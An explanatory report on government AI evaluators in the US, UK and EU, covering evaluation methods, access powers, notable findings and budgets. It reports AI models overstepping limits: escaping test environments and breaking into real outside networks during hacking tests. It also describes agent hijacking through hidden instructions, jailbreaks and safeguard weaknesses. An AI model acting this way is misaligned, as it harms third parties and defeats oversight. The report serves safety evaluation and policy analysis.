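# Government evaluators of AI: why states employ them, and what happens when they may not publish or meet outsiders

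## What do government AI evaluators do?

Government AI evaluators are scientists and engineers who test advanced AI systems and report what they can do. They try to find out, for instance, whether a new model could help someone break into a computer network or build a biological weapon, and how easily users can get around its safeguards. Britain set up the first public body for this work in November 2023, and the United States, the European Union, Japan and South Korea had one by the end of 2024.

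An in-house evaluator is a technical specialist on a government's own staff who tests AI systems. These specialists care most about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Most frontier models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the model's trained parameters, or "weights", on its own servers and sells access over the internet. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them, and the developer cannot take them back. Safeguards are measures that make a model refuse or block harmful requests. Developers train some of them into the model and add others as separate filters around it. Testing a model before its developer releases it is called pre-deployment evaluation.

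### One evaluation, step by step

In July 2026, the American testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published an unusually detailed account of one test. The 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model that Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly named Zhipu AI, had released on 16 June. Most of the steps are the same as in a pre-deployment evaluation, although this model was already public.

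Evaluators first need access to a model, and if it is open-weight they need nobody's permission. CAISI's staff downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and ran it on cloud servers they controlled. They reached the closed American models used for comparison through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model on someone else's machines. They did not use Z.ai's own API, and they warn that tests run through it might give different results, especially on safeguards. They tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2 rather than the full-precision one because Z.ai itself seems to serve the compressed version to customers. To check that they had installed the model correctly, they reran two tests on which Z.ai had published scores and reproduced the results.

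Evaluators can test an unreleased closed model only if its developer gives them access. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. In its May 2026 announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, NIST said that developers frequently provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

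Evaluators remove safeguards because a model that refuses a task, or reaches its usage limit partway through, scores below its true ability and can seem safer than it is. Their next job is to draw out the most the model can do, which specialists call elicitation. For the capability tests in the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested the American models with their outer filters off but left in place the refusals trained into each model, so even these scores may be somewhat below the models' full ability.

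Many of the tasks also require a model to take actions. For those, the staff ran each model in an "agent scaffold", software that lets it run commands and use the results to choose its next step. The scaffold came from Inspect, an open-source testing toolkit made by CAISI's British counterpart. Each model had a fixed limit on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The limit was a million per task on two of the benchmarks and half a million on a third. Output tokens counted in full, while input tokens counted for much less.

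Small choices in how a test is set up affect a model's benchmark score, so two honest laboratories can get different results for the same model. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores dropped by 5 to 10 per cent without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. CAISI's scores on one well-known programming benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', which its staff attribute to differences in prompts, scaffolds and budgets.

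CAISI ran nine benchmarks in cyber operations, software engineering, science and mathematics. On ExploitBench, a model receives a vulnerable build of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the patch that fixes the flaw. It must build the most powerful attack it can, and it earns points for each of 16 capabilities, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code. CTF-Archive consists of difficult "capture the flag" hacking puzzles. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, a model must rewrite a working command-line tool in another programming language, and hidden tests check the result. The comparison models in the table of scores were Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model.

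| Benchmark (score in per cent) | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | no score | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (Diamond) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
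| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The mathematics and GPQA rows are nearly useless for ranking the models because every model scores close to the top. PortBench separates them far better, and its questions are private, so they cannot have leaked into anyone's training data. Z.ai had described its model's coding ability as roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench CAISI measured it as significantly below the older Opus 4.6. The model trailed Opus 4.8 by 19 points on PortBench, compared with 12 on the public SWE-Bench Verified. These results do not prove that Z.ai trained on public test questions, since PortBench is only one benchmark and covers one kind of programming. But a reader with only the company's figures would have had no reason to suspect a gap.

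Nine separate scores do not add up to a ranking by themselves, and older models sat different tests. CAISI gets round this with item response theory, a method that psychologists devised for comparing students who take exams. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is one half. CAISI's staff estimated abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks, and plotted the abilities on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. A model that succeeds at a task half the time would succeed about 91 per cent of the time if it had 400 more points. The method makes the strong assumption that a single number can describe a model's ability on all tasks, and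 CAISI also fitted a separate scale for cyber skills. GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months before it, on the overall scale, but matched Opus 4.6, released four months before it, on the cyber scale.

CAISI uses the same scale for its working definition of "frontier". A model counts as frontier if it is more capable than every earlier model from developers in the same country. A Chinese model can therefore be a frontier model even if it is less capable than the American ones.

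CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release. The word "probably" is needed because DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly higher on PortBench, and the two models' science and mathematics scores lie within the stated margins of error. The table's clearest sign of a lead for GLM-5.2 is on the hacking puzzles, but DeepSeek's score there is estimated from a subset of tasks. Evaluators can also compare a model with people, but in this evaluation human performance was used only in designing some of the questions. GPQA Diamond, for example, keeps only questions that two experts both answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

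When evaluators test safeguards, they instead want the model as the public will use it. CAISI switched the American models' filters back on and ran the Chinese open-weight models without any, as someone hosting them at home would. One set of tests covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document so that an AI assistant reading it follows them. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. An automated system that kept generating new attacks was more successful, though GLM-5.2 resisted it for longer than the other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the American ones. That last result is based on a single attacker task.

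Other tests covered misuse by the user. CAISI staff sent GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious hacking requests, with and without "jailbreaks" (wordings designed to get past refusals), and it refused most of them either way. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without stating a bad purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models and much more often than American ones. CAISI graded those answers for compliance and detail, not accuracy, so a detailed but wrong answer would have counted as a failure of the safeguards. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also edit the weights to remove the refusals, so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easy misuse would be.

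After a pre-deployment evaluation, the evaluators report their findings directly to the developer. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, which announced the first agreements for such evaluations in 2024, promised the companies feedback on possible safety improvements, developed with the British institute. The companies decide whether to act on the feedback. NIST also describes a standing group of experts from several government agencies, the TRAINS Taskforce, whose members comment on the work and can join the testing.

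Publication is the last step and the easiest to skip. CAISI finished its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it on 17 July, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The document includes Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so someone was evidently still editing it that day. By November the center had stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

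### Who must ask, and who may demand

CAISI has had three names in under three years. It grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and opened in February 2024 as the US AI Safety Institute, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). It is part of NIST, which is a measurement and standards agency, not a regulator. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda of understanding that agreed to give it access to their major new models before and after release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) points out that these memoranda are not legally binding.

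In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It kept its testing role. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, the center was to concentrate on risks from cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and it gained a new duty to argue against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

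On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with three more companies: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The OpenAI and Anthropic agreements continued in renegotiated form, a spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The new terms also allow testing in classified settings.

All of this remained voluntary, even as the White House took more interest. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days with a model before release. The period was 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Two months after the order, the administration settled the details of tests for hacking ability. Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed days earlier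 that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The tests are also voluntary, according to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026).

On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered that "super intelligence" replace "artificial intelligence" throughout the executive branch. The Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page says the change recognises the technology's "limitless promise". CAISI then took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, its mandate is still to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It is also meant to assess foreign systems, including by searching them for backdoors, and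 to work with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies.

Britain's body is a few months older than CAISI. The government founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on 14 February 2025 (Thian, *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*). It gained a criminal misuse team with the new name, though Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said in the UK government press release that the institute's work would not change. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and covers a wider range of topics than CAISI. Besides hacking and safeguards, its staff study whether AI systems could copy themselves or evade human control, and how they might be used to sway people's opinions. Like CAISI, it has to ask companies for access to their models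 before release. It attributes this access to close collaboration with the companies and cites no legal power to insist on it.

Japan opened an institute in February 2024 within its Information-technology Promotion Agency, and South Korea opened one that November within ETRI, a state research institute. Neither of the new institutes is a regulator. Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, along with the US, the UK and the EU. The network's members work on common testing methods.

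The EU AI Office can demand access to general-purpose AI models. The European Commission created the Office within its own administration in early 2024. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, gives the Commission exclusive power over providers of these models and directs it to entrust that work to the Office. The providers' duties began on 2 August 2025. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that the powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. Lawmakers have postponed the Act's rules on "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, but that delay does not affect the powers over general-purpose models.

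*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how these powers escalate. Under Article 91, the Office can require documents and information. If those do not suffice, or if its Scientific Panel of independent experts raises a formal alert about a systemic risk, Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate the model and require access through an API or other means, including source code. Under Article 93, it can require a company to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

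The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogue with companies as the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The Office is the only body that can compel access to a model, but it may rely on outsiders to do the testing, because Article 92 allows it to appoint independent experts from the panel to evaluate a model on its behalf.

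## Why would a state test AI itself instead of relying on companies or contractors?

A state might want its own testers for four main reasons, even though it could bring in outside experts, as the EU AI Office does, or read the results that developers publish. First, developers know more about their models than anyone else, but they have an interest in how the results look. Second, a government without experts cannot tell whether a contractor has done the job well. Third, some tests depend on classified knowledge. Fourth, officials in an emergency need someone who can answer technical questions within hours.

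### What developers know and what they publish

A developer works with a model for months before anyone outside sees it. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. So even an honest developer publishes an edited account, and it has commercial reasons to edit in its own favour.

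*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a mild example. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report assessing the dangers of its own models. In it, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though not yet twofold. A private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public version contained nothing false, but someone who read only that version would have been more certain than Anthropic was that the speed-up was below two.

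Developers also disclose embarrassing facts about themselves. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the same risk report disclosed an eleven-month gap, from May 2025 to April 2026, in the filters that stop models from helping to build biological weapons. A government tester using the public version of the model would probably not have noticed. A state's own testers can learn what the developer knows only if the developer lets them see more than the finished product.

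Companies can also miss things about their own models. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests and reported three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that the company found a fourth in August, while gathering records to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. METR is a nonprofit, so this example supports outside scrutiny in general more than government testing.

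### What a government needs to know before it can buy advice

A government that pays someone else to test AI still has to judge the work. That takes what scholars of innovation call absorptive capacity, the ability to understand and use outside knowledge, which depends on what an organisation's own staff already know.

A government that hires a contractor to test AI still needs its own specialists. They have to decide what to test and how much effort the contractor should put into drawing out the model's abilities, then judge whether the test was set up well. An official who did not know how far a small budget or a poor prompt can lower a score could conclude that a model is safe when the test was inadequate. An office with no specialists has to take the contractor's word at every step. Even aviation regulators that let manufacturers' employees do part of the certification work need engineers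 who can check it.

Some tests also require classified knowledge. A tester can't tell whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon without knowing which facts would be useful, and governments keep many of those facts secret. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, to build a classifier, an automated filter that detects nuclear misuse. The classifier already runs on conversations with Claude, and early data suggested that it worked well. Anthropic says the government contributed knowledge of the subject and the company contributed the technical skill.

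That division of labour weakens the argument a little. The NNSA project is evidence that some tests need the state's knowledge, but the state did not need its own AI specialists to contribute it. Contractors can also hold security clearances. The case for in-house evaluators is stronger where one team has to combine expertise in weapons and AI, because a weapons expert may not know how to get past a model's refusals and an AI specialist may not recognise a dangerous answer.

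In an emergency, the developer is often both the main source of information and the party with the most to lose. Five US senators described one such case in a letter of 3 August 2026 (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). During an internal evaluation in July, OpenAI's models had escaped their test environment and broken into another company's network without being instructed to. An official who wanted to know that week whether it could happen again could ask OpenAI or a government tester who already knew OpenAI's models. A contractor hired after the incident would first have to negotiate access.

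### Flaws that government testers found

The best-documented findings were published on 12 September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described weaknesses that CAISI and UK AISI had found in their systems.

CAISI's staff found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computers the agent was using and posed as the user on other websites. CAISI's staff first thought that OpenAI's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with an attack on the AI model itself, which worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The team included specialists in both cybersecurity and AI agents, and a team with only one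 of those skills might well have stopped after concluding that the flaws were useless.

UK AISI spent May to August 2025 looking for ways around OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response, and the testers tried again, with meetings about once a week. OpenAI gave the testers models without the usual refusals, unreleased versions of the safeguards, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. The testers filed more than a dozen detailed reports. By the end, defeating the whole system took sophisticated techniques, and anyone developing such an attack would have set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned them before they succeeded.

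Anthropic gave government bodies in the US and UK several versions of the filters it uses to catch jailbreaks. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists several kinds of weakness these bodies found, including a universal jailbreak, which is a method that works for many different harmful requests. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards in response, because a patch would have stopped only that one attack.

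Almost all of the public detail comes from the companies. NIST (2025) mentioned the joint work briefly and sent readers to the two companies' blog posts, and so did the UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The companies chose which flaws to describe, and they described ones they had fixed or were fixing. Any findings that a company disputed or ignored would be missing. The accounts also don't show whether a good private team could have found the same flaws with the same access. OpenAI had other outside testers working on its biological safeguards, and its testing campaigns ran to more than 5,000 hours. Still, government staff found serious flaws that two leading developers had missed in their own products.

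More recent findings come mainly from Britain. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. It also reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

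A state that tests dangerous AI abilities itself can accidentally cause harm. UK AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, as was standard in UK AISI's tests, and ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. In 9 of the 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI reported this publicly on 4 August 2026 and no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests. Private testing does not avoid this risk. The four break-ins that Anthropic found in its own records all happened in tests built by one outside partner.

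### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In December 2026, governments had to judge cryptographic flaws that companies had found. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on Anthropic's website that they had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so cryptographers outside the small group with access cannot check the work.

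The public had first heard of the discoveries three days earlier, and the news was confusing. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said in a joint statement on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic had just published a theoretical attack on this newer encryption, so it was unclear which discovery the agencies meant. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, described a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets.

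On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. He said it concerned algorithms in use now, which he would not name, and was "not in the same ballpark" as the research that Anthropic had published that week. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The agency saw no immediate threat and kept its existing timetable, under which organisations should switch their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. The prime minister's office also agreed with the American assessment, according to *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026).

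This case supports the arguments from secrecy and from emergencies more strongly than any other here. The evidence was too dangerous to publish, but the public needed to know whether to worry. A government agency could receive the secret details and give an answer within a day of the first announcement, though the public still has to trust what Whitehouse says.

But the episode is weaker evidence for bodies like CAISI and UK AISI, because the officials who spoke came from the NSA and other cyber agencies. The NSA and GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, have employed cryptographers for decades. The episode also counts in favour of company-built tests, because the companies found the weaknesses with their own models and reported them without any legal order. A government that relied on this arrangement would depend on the next company doing the same.

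### What private evaluators can do without the state

METR is the best example of a private alternative. In early 2026 it ran a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part, and published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It has been willing to criticise companies that cooperate with it. In May, METR (2026) concluded that part of an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

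*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The three METR researchers had fairly limited access, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They did not attribute the low risk to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The researchers published the review on 20 October. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but did neither.

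A second METR team, equal to about two and a half full-time staff, had much deeper access and worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent.

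This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's team had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

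METR's report also shows why absorptive capacity matters. Its main measurement put progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. A minister deciding whether to intervene would need someone to explain which of these figures to take seriously, ideally someone who had seen the redacted evidence.

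Scale AI, a company that builds testing systems for business and government, developed a chemistry benchmark called DualChem with CAISI and released it on 28 October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the benchmark, which has 600 questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctorate-level knowledge checked them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly. The best managed about 67 per cent. The models' ratings of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts', and they usually answered even when they had identified the information as open to misuse. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

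Here the contractor brought skill in writing tests, while the government brought knowledge of the risks and chose chemistry as the subject. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said that the government must still analyse the results and make the policy decisions. He also argued that governments need their own tests because models learn the widely shared ones. His argument is sound, and CAISI keeps PortBench private for the same reason, though Scale would benefit if governments took his advice. A bigger weakness of the partnership is that it was slow. Its first benchmark, DualChem, came out 20 months after Scale and the government announced the partnership in February 2025.

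Private evaluators can do excellent technical work without the state, sometimes with better access than governments have. They can also criticise a developer in public. Governments already depend on them in some respects. METR, for example, lists UK AISI as a partner and gives technical help to the EU AI Office.

Private evaluators cannot require a company to give them access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. The point about authority is hard to dispute, since METR works at Anthropic by invitation. Concerns about independence also apply to governments, because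 they recruit from the same small field. For example, CAISI's staff in 2026 included Paul Christiano, who once led work on alignment at OpenAI.

A legislature can demand what a company has withheld. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see METR's full findings. But CAISI and UK AISI cannot compel disclosure, and they too test by invitation. A state therefore gains an advantage in access by giving someone legal powers, as the EU has, rather than by merely employing testers.

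Any evaluator that holds secrets risks having them stolen. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Hiring government staff would not solve this problem. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, also thinks that people talk about outsiders "verifying" and "auditing" safety as if the science were more advanced than it is. A draft bill in Congress proposes licensing private auditors, but the government would still need experts to judge which auditors deserved a licence.

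### CAISI tested, but others decided

All of these arguments depend on the people in charge using what their experts tell them, which it seems they largely did not do in June 2026.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It used export controls, rules that restrict sending sensitive technology abroad, and cited an undisclosed national security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it shut down both models for everyone. The government let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls entirely on 30 June. In a letter published by Senator Schiff's office, senators wrote that the concern was later described as a narrow jailbreak finding, but they did not name the source of that description. If it is accurate, the order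 depended on the kind of technical question that CAISI exists to answer.

CAISI appears to have tested the model only days before the shutdown, and its head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities. But Transformer found that this work had little apparent influence on the decision, which it attributes to a struggle among people close to the president, including Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former AI adviser David Sacks. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday, but Transformer credits Bessent and Wiles with pressing the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore access.

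Members of Congress could not tell what part the experts had played. On 18 June two Republicans and two Democrats in the House wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, asking him to explain the technical evaluations behind the order, who had prepared them, and whether other models had the same ability (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In August the five senators were still asking which agencies evaluate models, which officials decide, and what role CAISI and other bodies play.

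Nobody in the federal government is legally required to listen to CAISI, and without its results there is no way to know whether officials overruled their experts, agreed with them or never looked at the findings. The episode therefore does not prove that in-house testing is useless, but it shows that a state can have capable testers inside the department that issues an order and still leave it unclear whether their work mattered.

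Other government experts may have more influence. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, relays an Axios report that the NSA's oversight of unreleased models works like "a secret regulatory regime", and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. If so, technical advice from an intelligence agency does influence decisions in Washington, but outsiders have even less chance of checking it.

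UK AISI has no power to block a model either, but it has better routes to the people who decide. It is part of a government department, works with the NCSC and contributes to the work of regulators. Transformer reported in mid-2026 that the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI, and that its interim director had been chief AI officer at GCHQ. A worrying test result could therefore reach the prime minister through someone who understood how the testers had produced it. However, Transformer does not name any British decision that such a result changed, and because this route depends on Leung holding both jobs, it could disappear when either is next filled.

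## How do governments hire, pay and keep people who can test frontier AI?

UK AISI has several times as much money as CAISI, but it does not pay its specialists more. Its staff, apart from senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000), according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). CAISI's recent job postings go up to about $197,000. Leading AI companies can offer far more. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in autumn 2025 that technical staff at the top companies could easily get seven-figure packages, and that some got hundreds of millions of dollars. Governments have to attract people with something other than pay, and much of what they offer is easy to take away.

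### Staff and budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) said in August 2025 that it employed about 250 people, about 90 of them technical staff. It now reports more than 100 technical staff on its website. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the whole institute had roughly 100 employees, but that figure probably leaves out the people in policy, operations and strategy.

The EU AI Office had more than 140 staff by mid-2026, a commissioner told the European Parliament (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Just over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit. The Office also promotes AI in Europe, and its staff include lawyers, economists and administrators. When its powers over general-purpose models took effect in August 2026, the safety and compliance units had 71 people between them, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New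 AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

The Commission expects to add about 40 people to those two units during 2027, including lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, if the budget allows. If it fills every post and nobody leaves, the units will have about 111 people. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that they needed at least 200.

CAISI is the smallest of the three, though its exact size is less certain. Transformer estimates that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff. That would put CAISI below about 80 people if the estimate includes everyone at UK AISI, or at perhaps 30 if it includes only technical staff.

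Two published comparisons of the American and British budgets look inconsistent, almost entirely because they use different figures for the American one. The Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, reported that CAISI's $10 million a year is about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer reported that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding. UK AISI says it receives £66 million per financial year, or about $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used in May. That is 8.8 times $10 million, so one-ninth would have been slightly closer than the AP's one-eighth, but rounding or a different exchange rate could explain the gap.

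Transformer puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million this year. That includes half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a pot of federal money for upgrading agencies' technology, because CAISI is spreading the loan over two years. This is presumably the same $10 million that MeriTalk reported the fund awarded the institute in July 2024. The $88 million is 5.9 times CAISI's $15 million.

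Transformer's ratio is the better guide to what CAISI can spend this year. The AP's ratio is more useful to a manager who wants to hire someone for four years and cannot count on a loan that runs out in two. The £360 million also cited for UK AISI is a total for several years, so comparing it with CAISI's annual $10 million greatly exaggerates the gap.

The EU AI Office's funding is hard to compare with either. Transformer quoted the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, as putting it at €46.5 million (about $55 million), less than half of the £100 million that UK AISI started with. Transformer did not say how many years either sum had to last, and the Office's funding has to cover much more than testing.

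UK AISI also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of publicly funded computing power, so its staff can run long tests without using money needed for salaries. Neither CAISI's careers page nor the AI Office's latest call for applicants offers anything similar.

### How many specialists $10 million employs

CAISI's budget sets a fairly low ceiling on its staff. If *B* is the budget, *s* the average salary and *o* the overheads as a share of salary, the number of people it can employ is

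N = B / (s × (1 + o)).

In early 2026, NIST's federal job listing *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* offered a salary of $121,785 to $197,200 a year. Overheads, which have to be guessed, include pension and health contributions, payroll taxes, offices, travel, security, and managers and administrators who do no testing. The table shows how many specialists CAISI could employ with $10 million if overheads were 30, 50 or 100 per cent of salary and it spent nothing on computing.

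| Average salary | Overheads 30% | Overheads 50% | Overheads 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $121,785 (bottom of the range) | 63 | 55 | 41 |
| $159,500 (middle) | 48 | 42 | 31 |
| $197,200 (top) | 39 | 34 | 25 |

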